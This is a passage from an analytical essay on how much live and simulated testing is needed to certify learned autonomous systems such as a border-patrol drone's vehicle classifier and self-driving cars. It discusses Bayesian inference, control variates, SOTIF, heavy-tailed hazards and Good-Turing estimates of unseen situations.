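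Bayesian statistics includes such background knowledge in the calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Trials without failures carry little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks a convenient one may unknowingly make the result too optimistic.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that statement for the one that makes the conclusion weakest. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ at ε itself and the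 rest only just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds in the system's favour by (1 − ε)/(1 − p). To reach a confidence of c, the number of clean trials is approximately

n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question, with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who begins 90 percent sure that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who begins 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

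For the drone, with a limit of one error in 1,000 and a goal of one in 10,000, the formula requires about 830 clean sightings for the confident assessor and about 5,700 for the doubtful one, compared with 2,995 under the simple rule. But the 830 sightings only raise the confident assessor's odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Most of the final confidence existed before the first patrol, so the case for the drone depends on where that earlier confidence came from.

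Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. They would moderate it using the record of how often similar verified systems turned out to be free of faults. The drone's patrol boundary could have such a subsystem, but its vehicle labels could not, so an assessor would struggle to justify 90 percent.

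With this method, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim better than the goal ε, because the prior gives no reason to believe in anything lower. Once deaths occur, conservative inference also requires more miles than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, compared with about five billion under RAND's approach.

Doubt about the prior evidence can overwhelm the evidence itself. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gave a workshop audience the example of newly certified airliners. If 90 percent of new models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while 10 percent are much worse at 10⁻², then a passenger who knows nothing more accepts a risk of up to

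0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The favourable 90 percent contributes almost nothing to the total. The same arithmetic applies to a simulator. If simulated patrols indicate one error in 100,000 sightings, but there is a one in ten chance that the simulator is badly wrong and the real rate is one in 50, the rate to plan for is about one in 500. Strigini proposes monitoring operation closely, which gradually lowers the bound as long as there are no surprises, and making a weaker backup claim that would still hold if the main one failed.

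### Evidence after an update

All these figures apply only if the system under test stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million clean miles before its developers release a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and no more are needed. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor has strong evidence about the engineering goal only for the old version. The figures are the same for an unchanged car moved to a new city whose roads may be more dangerous.

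Repairs raise the same difficulty as new features. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how harmful it could be. Engineers can gain confidence in the fix only by running the repaired software for a long time without failure.

Developers can retrain a classifier before its test is complete. A drone that flies two patrols a day and passes 20 civilian vehicles on each needs 75 days to collect 2,995 sightings. If developers retrain the classifier every three weeks, no version completes its test. Ten drones with identical software would finish in about eight days, so the time needed depends on fleet size as well as the number of sightings required.

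Testers can recover part of the old evidence by running each new classifier on images with known true labels from past patrols, which takes minutes for thousands of sightings. This is sound while the drone follows its set route, because the classifier's output doesn't then affect the images. It doesn't work once the drone leaves the route to follow a vehicle, because a different label would have produced a different flight and so different images. The recordings also lose value if developers train on them or repeatedly pick the version that scores best on them.

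The hardest case is a drone that keeps learning between sightings, because its chance of error, p, can change from one sighting to the next. The chance of no errors in n sightings is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). After n sightings without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that the average of p₁ to pₙ was below about 3/n. But the authority is certifying the next sighting, and pₙ₊₁ belongs to a version of the drone that nobody has tested. Ten such drones on ten routes also become ten different systems, so their records cannot simply be pooled.

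Developers can freeze learning between releases, which makes the problem the same as for updates. If they don't, the authority needs a limit on how much learning can change the drone's behaviour. That limit has to come from the design because past trials cannot provide it.

### What simulated trials add

Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on roads. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, Waymo would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles years ago. A statistical technique called control variates gives a more defensible estimate of how many real miles simulation can replace.

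This is easiest to see with a quantity that varies on every flight, such as the distance at which the drone recognises a truck. Testers fly 100 scenarios with the real drone and get an average of 600 metres. The same 100 scenarios average 750 metres in simulation, so the simulator is too optimistic. The testers then simulate 900 more scenarios drawn from the same conditions of use, and the simulated average falls to 700 metres. The original 100 scenarios were evidently a little easier than usual, which raised their simulated average by 50 metres, so the testers lower the real average to correct for this. With a weight of 0.8 on the correction, the estimate is 600 − 0.8 × 50 = 560 metres.

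In general, let F be the live result of a scenario and G the simulated one. Testers run n scenarios both ways and N others only in simulation. The estimate of the live average is

μ̂ = F̄ₙ − β(Ḡₙ − Ḡ_N)

Here F̄ₙ and Ḡₙ are averages over the paired scenarios, Ḡ_N is the average over the extra ones, and β is the weight. The two simulated averages have the same expected value, so the correction averages out to zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the simulator is wrong by the same 150 metres every time. Its variance is

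Var(μ̂) = (σ_F² − 2βrσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²)/n + β²σ_G²/N

where σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations of the live and simulated results and r is the correlation between them. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight, β = [N/(n + N)] · rσ_F/σ_G. Substituting it leaves

Var(μ̂) = (σ_F²/n) · [1 − r²N/(n + N)]

The first factor is the variance from live trials alone, so the bracket measures how much simulation reduces it. The table shows this reduction for 100 live trials.

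| Correlation r | Variance remaining with 900 extra simulations | Equivalent number of live trials | Equivalent with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 369 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 129 | 133 |
| 0.07 | 99.6% | 100 | 100 |

If a simulator's results have a correlation of 0.5 with live results, unlimited simulation is worth only 33 more live flights. Testers with such a simulator should spend money on making it more realistic before buying more computing time.

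Robotics researchers have begun to measure these correlations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, proved the variance formula for this setting and applied it to cars and a walking robot. For the cars, they used a simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive and renders it again from the sensor data. They paired 138 real episodes at intersections with simulated versions and added 781 more simulated episodes. For the distance to the nearest other vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 83 percent. Real testing alone would have needed 807 episodes to reach the same variance.

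The four-legged robot gave the opposite result. Luo and colleagues commanded it to walk at various speeds and measured how far its actual speed deviated from the command, then did the same in simulation. Across 200 paired runs, the correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance by less than 0.5%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to about 0.62, and by their calculation 145 paired runs could then replace 200.

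One robot's controller was trained in simulation, yet its errors there barely correlated with its errors in the real world. The correlation should therefore be measured for each system and each quantity. The cars' correlation of 0.995 also comes from a simulator that replays real drives, and it may not hold for generated traffic.

Luo and colleagues state that their proof requires paired and extra scenarios to be drawn at random from the conditions of use, and that it covers averages but not rare extremes. Parallel testing already produces pairs, since engineers compare the simulated and real drone on the same tasks. But its program favours difficult tasks, so testers would have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling. They would also have to measure the correlation on flights that engineers did not use for tuning.

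*Sim2Val* estimates the optimal weight from the data, and with few live trials that estimate can overstate how much the simulator helps. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) compares control variates with other ways of combining real robot trials and cheaper proxy data. Control variates gave tighter intervals when the correlation was high and the required confidence modest. With few real trials, however, an optimistic choice of weight could produce intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. Control variates are therefore less suitable when an authority demands high confidence from a handful of live firings.

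Other work relaxes the need for pairs. Prediction-powered inference, a related technique, substitutes a model's predictions for missing real measurements and corrects them using a smaller set of real ones. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to unpaired data, such as real results from an earlier version of a robot and simulated results from the new one. It trains a network to link the two and uses that network as the control variate. This could let the drone's testers use flights by older versions after each retraining, provided the learned relation still holds for the new classifier.

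### When no live trial has failed

Recognition distance differs on every flight, so even 100 flights provide plenty of information. Mislabelling a civilian truck, however, is a yes-or-no event that the authority hopes never to see. If no live trial has failed, every F is zero, and so is the estimated variance of F. There is then no correlation to measure, the best weight comes out at zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Testers who want a valid bound have to go back to 3/n.

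More simulation does not repair this. The live failure rate has two parts:

P(live failure) = P(live failure that the simulator reproduces) + P(live failure that the simulator misses)

The rate of real failures that the simulator also predicts can be no higher than the failure rate in simulation, which testers can measure very precisely with millions of runs. Failures that the simulator misses show up only in live trials. After n live trials without a failure, their rate could still be as high as about 3/n, however many simulations testers have run.

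For example, melting snow on the lens, which the simulator does not model, might cause one error in 1,000 sightings. The drone would have a 61 percent chance of completing 500 live sightings without that error, and ten million simulated sightings would not change that chance. To rule out an error rate that high with 95 percent confidence, testers would need the same 2,995 live sightings as before.

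Simulation saves live trials here only if testers have evidence that it misses few failures, which a record of past failures could provide. If the simulator had reproduced 45 of 50 errors that the drone made on earlier patrols, an assessor could reasonably estimate that it catches about nine in ten and scale up the simulated failure rate to allow for the rest. That estimate would be most credible for small changes to the same classifier, because a new version may fail for new reasons. The 50 known errors also exclude any that nobody noticed.

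### Live trials that check a digital missile

The Chinese weapons researchers Jia, Pan and Cheng (2026) have worked on a smaller question that live trials can answer. In *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation*, they calculate how many live trials testers need to evaluate the digital model of a piece of equipment. Their example is a tactical missile whose model has several subsystems, each with its own outputs. The six outputs they list require at least 29, 21, 6, 9, 12 and 7 live trials respectively.

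These trials test the model, to help an engineer decide whether a simulated output is close enough to the live one to use in digital tests. For the two most demanding outputs, the plan sets a value of 0.85 or 0.89 against an alternative of 0.7. The notation suggests that these are success proportions. If so, the trials separate a good model from a clearly poor one, and 29 or 21 trials is a plausible number for such a coarse distinction.

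The same trials provide much less evidence about rare failures of the missile. If all 29 went perfectly, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would still be nearly 10 percent. With six perfect trials, it would be 39 percent. Testers might validate the model with these few firings, run it 100,000 times and report a failure rate of one in 10,000. That figure would depend on how well the model represents conditions beyond the firings, and Strigini's calculation shows that even a small doubt about the model could dominate the estimate.

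Physics may supply much of the missing confidence for a missile, as for a satellite, but it cannot do so for the drone's classifier.

### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest optimistic reply to these limits in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. They accept that nobody can prove a complex robot or car safe in every situation, and consider ordinary simulation too unreliable because it can badly underestimate risk. They propose instead to prove that the risk remaining in use is below a stated threshold θ, then to lower θ step by step as the system improves.

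The proof divides the possible scenarios in two. For one set, which they call Ω, formal methods (mathematical verification of the system against a model) show that no failure occurs. For everything outside Ω, they show that the risk is below θ if

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ

The sampling error arises because testers run a finite number of simulations. The system gap is the change in the failure rate caused by simulating the drone imperfectly, and the environment gap is the change caused by simulating its surroundings imperfectly, including errors in how often each situation occurs. The theorem is sound. In a short proof, He and colleagues start from the true risk, replace the real surroundings and then the real system with simulated ones, and add the largest error each replacement could cause.

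This approach improves on treating the sim-to-real gap as a caveat at the end of a test report, because it includes the gap in the calculation and requires testers to quantify it. It also allows rare failures, as any realistic certificate for a learned system must.

More computing or a better choice of simulated cases can shrink the sampling error. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulated city traffic. The researchers made dangerous encounters more frequent, corrected for this statistically, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator would have to exaggerate the danger about a thousandfold for the software to be as safe as a human driver, so the result is good grounds for rejecting the software.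 A simulated rate equal to the human one would be much weaker grounds for accepting a car, because even a modest gap between simulation and reality could reverse the verdict. The researchers also ran vehicles on a physical track, but only to show that their tests were feasible there. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng worked on both this study and the proposal.

The gap terms are the difficult part of the proposal. Suppose the drone's threshold is one error in 1,000 sightings, and the simulated error rate and the sampling error add up to three in 10,000. The two gaps may then add up to at most seven in 10,000. If one real sighting in 100 is in falling snow, which the simulator lacks, and the classifier errs on one in ten of those, snow alone contributes about one error in 1,000. The total then exceeds the threshold, but testers can know that only if someone has measured the classifier's error rate in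 snow.

Formal verification lowers the sampling error, because testers can concentrate their simulations on the unverified scenarios, but it does not change the system gap or the environment gap. He and colleagues show this in their supplementary proof by comparing the errors with and without the verified set Ω. They expect that having fewer scenarios to model will make the gaps easier to control. This is plausible, but testers would still need live evidence about the unverified scenarios.

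The amount of evidence needed depends on the failure threshold. He and colleagues mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle goods. Under the 3/p rule, this requires about 30,000 failure-free trials, which a robot handling 500 items an hour completes in 60 hours without any simulation. They also mention 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft. Testers would have to bound both gaps more tightly than one failure in a billion hours, which live trials cannot do, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The proposal would help most between these extremes, where testers can run some live trials but not many, and the simulator has a good record.

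Software updates and adversaries make certification harder. He and colleagues say that engineers must repeat the verification after every update, because a single update may change the system greatly, and they know of no effective alternative in practice. Faster simulation would shorten that work, but engineers would still need new live tests to measure the gap between the simulation and the updated system. He and colleagues would treat people who react to the system as adversaries, and evaluate the worst behaviour that is reasonable given expert knowledge, laws and regulations. Such limits are credible for other motorists because of traffic law, but an enemy trying to get a civilian truck classified as military does not accept them.

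He and colleagues present their work as a roadmap and acknowledge that both gaps are hard to calculate. For the environment gap, they suggest estimating density ratios, which compare how often a scenario occurs in reality with how often the simulator generates it. Testers can estimate this ratio for haze or a low sun if both occur in the real and simulated records. The simulator never generates the trailer stacked with pipes, so the ratio for that scenario has no finite value, however many simulated patrols testers add.

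## Situations and behaviours missing from the test space

A simulator cannot produce an object, a kind of weather or a tactic that nobody has built into it, so a program that searches the simulator for failures cannot find those that depend on one. The program can still find a dangerous combination, such as haze and sunlight, that no engineer had in mind. Koopman (2018) therefore overstates the limits of simulation in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, by saying that it, like testing on a closed track, "only tests things you have thought of". Whether adaptive testing can reach an unlisted situation depends on why it is missing.

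### Four reasons why tests miss a situation

The easiest case is an unlisted combination of factors that the simulator already has, such as the fuel truck in thick haze under a low sun. The only obstacle is the number of combinations. Twenty factors with four values each give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and a simulator that ran a thousand a second would need 35 years to try them all. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) divides 1,104 hours of ordinary simulated driving into 113,767 segments and classifies each by its features. Of the possible classes, 3,702 never occurred. The researchers could not examine that many in detail, so they looked for pairs of features that had never appeared together.

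Repeating a fixed list of tests doesn't help find situations missing from the list. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe this as the "pesticide paradox", in which software debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Adaptive testing is a good remedy, since it can steer towards combinations that neither the list nor ordinary driving includes. If it finds a failure in simulation, a real flight then shows whether that failure also occurs outside the simulator.

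Failures that depend on a factor absent from the model are much harder to find. The simulator holds every such factor fixed, usually by leaving it out, as with snow on the lens or trailers stacked with pipes. A drone that fails only when one of these factors changes therefore produces the same simulated results as a drone that never fails. A better search changes which modelled conditions the program tries first, but it cannot distinguish the two drones. Adee, in a thesis on the safety of automated vehicles, distinguishes complete ignorance of a factor from randomness and from ordinary lack of knowledge, and concludes that engineers can never wholly disregard it when a vehicle operates in open surroundings.

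This argument is valid but applies less widely than it seems to, because a modelled factor can have the same effect as a missing one. A simulator without smoke may still have haze, which could look similar on camera. Koopman describes experiments that corrupt sensor data directly, for instance with blur, and finds that perception software performs badly. Such tests cover many unlisted causes that damage the image in a similar way, but they do not cover the farm trailer, because its image is sharp.

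Language models can also suggest things that engineers forgot. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one model to propose scenarios and another to criticise them. They then run the scenarios in simulation and use the results to guide the next round. Such a model might well propose a trailer carrying irrigation pipes, but someone would still have to add a realistic trailer to the simulator. Hodge and her co-authors accept that a specification of the operating conditions may not capture every possible scenario.

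Real testing matters most here, because real flights vary *u* even if nobody has thought of it. However, they encounter rare factors only by chance. A test range also holds many factors constant, so a thousand flights over a desert range will not include melting snow.

An opponent who chooses situations after seeing the system creates a different problem. He and colleagues separate "naturalistic" variables, such as weather, whose frequencies hardly depend on the system, from "adversarial" ones, whose frequencies depend on it strongly. Suppose a tarpaulin pattern that occurs in one sighting in a million makes the classifier label a civilian truck as military. The pattern adds almost nothing to the error rate until an opponent learns about it and covers a whole civilian convoy in the same tarpaulin. The authority then needs to know the worst case, which an average over ordinary traffic doesn't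 provide.

Adaptive testing resembles an opponent because it chooses each situation after seeing how the drone responded to the last one. It can find the tarpaulin if the simulator includes tarpaulins. But a search that finds nothing gives little protection. If testers try 10,000 random patterns without an error, the three-over-n rule puts the share of patterns that fool the classifier at no more than about 0.03 percent. Out of a billion possible patterns, up to 300,000 could still fool it, and an opponent needs only one. In live trials, a team playing the enemy can try real paint, netting and decoys that the simulator lacks, but a real opponent can keep studying the drone in service after the trial ends.

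Tests of individual systems can miss emergent behaviour among them, even if every system passes. For example, one drone might report that a truck may be military. A second drone treats the report as evidence, reaches the same judgement and reports its agreement, which the first drone treats as independent confirmation. A simulation with both drones and their radio link could expose this error, and an adaptive search could look for the conditions that make it worse, but the number of joint conditions grows quickly as drones are added. If each drone can be in ten different conditions, two drones have 100 joint conditions and ten drones have ten billion.

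The simulation must also include whatever connects the systems. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman notes that driverless taxis rely on remote human assistants, and that many cars could need help at once during an incident such as a power outage. If 500 cars each need an assistant 1 percent of the time, five assistants are busy on average. An outage that disables the traffic lights could produce hundreds of calls within minutes. A simulation of only cars and roads leaves out the queue for assistants, and a road test with ten cars produces too few calls to fill it. Real trials include actual radio delays and staff, but only for as many vehicles as the testers can afford to run.

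### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers already have a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF: a camera and classifier may work exactly as designed and still misread a scene. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Applied to the patrol drone, the four areas look like this:

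| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a truck in clear light | Area 2: a truck in thick haze, which the drone has mislabelled in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a new type of tractor that the drone would label correctly | Area 3: the trailer stacked with pipes |

Hodge and colleagues explain that verification focuses on known unsafe scenarios and validation on unknown ones. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness, and then improve the system or restrict its use. Khan lists systematic analysis, dedicated experiments and standard industry practice as ways to evaluate the unknown unsafe scenarios.

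According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), which quotes the standard, ISO 21448 requires engineers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unidentified scenarios is within acceptance limits. They don't have to find every unknown hazard, but they must estimate this risk, and a search for failures doesn't meet that requirement. Before release, they must also set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. One method the standard offers is to vary scenario parameters systematically or at random, which can reach unlisted combinations of those parameters but not factors that were left out.

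*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a systematic review, found that no existing automated method models the real world completely. It also found no objective way to distinguish known from unknown scenarios, because the answer depends on whose knowledge counts. The loaded trailer, for example, may be unknown to the drone's engineers but familiar to every farmer along the border. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards more broadly because their terminology emphasises specifically identified hazards, although vehicles without drivers operate in an open world.

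### Koopman's heavy tail

Whether testers can find enough of the unknown hazards depends on how the risk is distributed among them. Koopman compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

Suppose a car meets a surprise once every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the test brings up each one about ten times, and the developers have a good chance of fixing them all. If there are 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the test reveals only about 1 percent of them. After the developers fix those thousand or so, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is almost no improvement.

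Koopman uses the term "heavy tail" for a situation in which each rare event contributes very little risk, but there are so many that their total risk matters. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this argument to ISO 21448. With a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards to reach high confidence may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

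The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish whether driving has a heavy tail. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In the later essay he expects a heavy tail, because the world keeps changing and ordinary things combine in many ways. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but a car should respond to them very differently.

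### Estimating what nobody has seen

The best reply to Koopman is that testers can estimate the total probability of everything they have not yet seen, without naming any of it. The method is the Good-Turing estimate. Testers sort their observations into types, count the types that occurred exactly once, f₁, and divide by the number of observations, n:

Û = f₁/n

Û estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen. If an observation's type appears nowhere else in the sample, that observation would have been of a new type to someone who had seen only the others. The share of such observations is f₁/n. If type *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected total probability of the types still unseen after n − 1 observations.

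The estimate would distinguish Koopman's two worlds. If there are 100 surprises that each appear about ten times in a billion miles, almost none should appear exactly once. If there are 100,000 much rarer surprises, about 990 should appear exactly once over the same distance. That gives an estimated rate of 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure for the car after its repairs. The developers would know they had a heavy tail after seeing only 1 percent of the surprises in it.

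Suppose analysts sort 10,000 of the patrol drone's sightings into types by vehicle, load, light and weather, and 60 types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting belongs to a new type is then 60/10,000, or 0.6 percent.

The margin of error depends on how cautious the testers want to be. The mean squared error of the estimate is below 1/n, a result Böhme (2018) uses for software testing in *STADS*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error then exceeds √(20/n) at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of types. With 10,000 sightings, this margin is 4.5 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 5.1 percent. A common approximation calculates the standard error from the counts as √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. That gives √110/10,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 percent.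 This interval is much tighter, but the approximation fails when f₁ and f₂ are very small.

An unseen type may not be dangerous, so 0.6 percent is an estimated upper bound on the errors that unseen types cause. This is six times the limit of one error in 1,000. If the drone labelled all 10,000 sightings correctly, the three-over-n rule gives a tighter bound of 0.03 percent on all its errors, including those on unseen types, because real sightings contain trailers in their natural proportion.

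Good-Turing is more useful to an authority that relies on simulation. If the simulator represents every type in the 10,000 sightings, then

total error rate ≤ errors on represented types + probability of unseen types

The last term quantifies situations that the simulator cannot generate. Estimating it requires only recorded flights and someone to sort the sightings, with no need to check the classifier's answers. The first term still depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the types it includes.

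### What species counts do for software tests

Böhme took the method from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife their samples have missed. A fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each path through the code as a species.

In one experiment, a fuzzer tested an image-reading library for 12 hours. It tried 63.6 million inputs without finding a crash, and found 447 paths that had each been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. An engineer could use these figures to decide when to stop testing.

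Böhme adds in a footnote that all such statistical claims hold only over the fuzzer's own search space. The same applies to simulated patrols. Ten million of them might produce no new types for weeks, which would show that the program had nearly exhausted what the simulator can generate. They could not be used to estimate how many real vehicles the simulator lacks, because that requires observations from the real drone.

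Adaptive testing also makes prediction harder, because the program changes how it chooses inputs as it learns. Ten minutes into the image-library test, Böhme's formula predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7 percent of the code's statements after 15 minutes. The fuzzer reached 83.3 percent, because it had begun to choose its inputs differently. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive campaigns, and developed new ones to correct for this. An engineer who trusts the usual estimators may stop testing even though reaching the permitted risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Parallel testing also adapts, so an ordinary Good-Turing estimate from its simulated half could be too optimistic for the same reason.

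The method can also overestimate the chance of another surprise when new features appear together. The first run with the trailer might include a new load, a new vehicle shape and a new kind of shadow, and counting all three separately inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which this makes the estimated probability exceed ten. They instead count the test runs that contain at least one feature seen in no other run, which reduces the median error on real programs to a fifth. Their theory still assumes that the way tests are sampled does not change.

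### How complete are collections of driving scenarios?

The number of types that occur only once depends on how finely analysts sort the sightings. If they treat every number plate as a separate type, nearly every sighting is a new type. If they use only "truck" and "car", they soon stop finding new types, and they count the trailer as one or the other.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured this effect on recordings from German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort short scenes into categories, then added an imaginary category that the recordings had missed. They repeatedly drew scenes at random to calculate how many a collection would need for a 95 percent chance of containing every category, including the imaginary one. If the missing category occurs once in 1,000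 scenes, the collection would need 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128, because finer sorting creates rare categories that take longer to collect. Roßberg and colleagues had no reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories.

When the missing category occurs only once in 100,000 scenes, all their schemes need between about 296,000 and 302,000 scenes, close to the 300,000 given by the three-over-p rule. But their method assumes that only one category is missing. If there are 1,000 categories that rare, a collection of 300,000 scenes will still lack about 50. Good-Turing avoids this problem because it estimates the combined probability of all missing categories.

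A simple coverage percentage can mislead. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from motorway recordings and sorted them into ten categories. About 75 percent of the moments in the data belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for cars with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100 percent without any new recordings. The researchers warn that full coverage can still miss important information, and they leave open how to measure whether the data are complete. They also call for research on how closely the conditions that designers planned for match the conditions that vehicles meet.

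*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the remaining risk can be unknown even after 100 percent coverage, and that finding more bugs does not by itself make a vehicle safer. It proposes that testers stop when the remaining risk is low enough for assessors to accept. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of test scenarios with the unknown mix of real conditions and reports the difference as an interval. An interval is less misleading than a single percentage because it can show how uncertain the estimate is.

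Sorting situations into types also matters because testers may treat a whole type as safe once the system has handled one example. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most did not choose rationally between manoeuvres or give reproducible results. If a car can pass and then fail in the same situation, one success is weak evidence that it will handle that situation again, and even weaker evidence that it will handle similar ones.

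### What war changes

Good-Turing assumes that the sightings are a random sample from the operational distribution, that this distribution stays stable, and that analysts sort sightings the same way throughout. A drone that patrols the same border road in peacetime may nearly satisfy these assumptions. Even then, the estimate misses vehicle types that appear only in groups, such as convoys of ten, because they are never counted exactly once.

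Tests for wartime use cannot meet the sampling assumption, because nobody can draw a random sample of situations from a war that has not happened. Exercises instead reflect what one's own side expects the enemy to do. Data from patrols in earlier conflicts may help with terrain and weather, but it reflects the previous enemy's vehicles and tactics.

The estimate assumes stable conditions, but the opponent changes them once fighting starts. Suppose the drone's peacetime record gives a 0.6 percent chance of encountering a new type of vehicle, and the enemy then introduces a decoy that makes up 5 percent of all vehicles on the road. The estimate is immediately too low by almost a factor of ten. Testers could start again with recent sightings, but with only 200 of them, the cautious error term is 32 percentage points. A longer record would reduce that error but would include sightings from conditions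 that no longer exist.

The assumption about sorting holds up best, because analysts can fix their categories in advance and keep to them. A careful opponent can still exploit those categories, for example with a decoy built to look like a familiar tractor. Analysts may file it under "tractor", where it doesn't count as new. As such sightings accumulate, n rises but f₁ does not, so the estimated chance of a surprise falls even as the danger grows. In wartime, therefore, the estimate is useful mainly for surprises from terrain, weather and civilian traffic that the war has not changed.

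### Correcting the model after a surprise

The strongest Chinese answer is that the model need not be complete, because the real system keeps correcting it. The parallel testing loop is meant to do this, so that a factor missing from the model can be added once a real drone encounters it. He and colleagues suggest a similar process in statistical terms, in which testers would use information from the real system to refine the simulated one during testing, and would improve the simulated surroundings where they differ most from reality.

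This answer is better than Koopman's second world suggests, since engineers can learn about many surprises from one. After seeing a trailer stacked with pipes, they can also prepare for trailers stacked with poles or timber. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Suppose the 100,000 surprises fall into 1,000 families of 100, and seeing one member allows engineers to fix the whole family. A billion miles would then reveal about 63 percent of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to about 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if each repair fixed only one surprise.

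The calculation assumes that every repair works. Koopman warns in the later essay that training a system on an unusual case may not fix the failure. Engineers also have to notice the surprise, and if a drone mislabels a trailer, the mistake goes undetected unless someone finds out what the vehicle was.

Western safety engineers also rely on correcting systems after deployment. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) starts from the fact that developers cannot foresee every situation. If field evidence shows that a design decision led them to underestimate the risk, they must re-evaluate the system and distribute the necessary updates. This duty makes a system safer over time, but it doesn't let the authority predict how the system will behave in the next unfamiliar situation.

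Developers can correct an error only after an unexpected case has exposed it, so the value of the correction depends on what happens before it is ready. A trailer mislabelled on a test range takes some engineering time to fix, but in service the first error may send a second drone after a civilian vehicle. If ten drones each fly two patrols a day and pass 20 vehicles per patrol, they make 8,400 sightings in three weeks. If retraining the classifier takes those three weeks, an enemy decoy that makes up 5 percent of traffic will appear about 420 times before the corrected version flies.

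## Experiments with tests that adapt to the system

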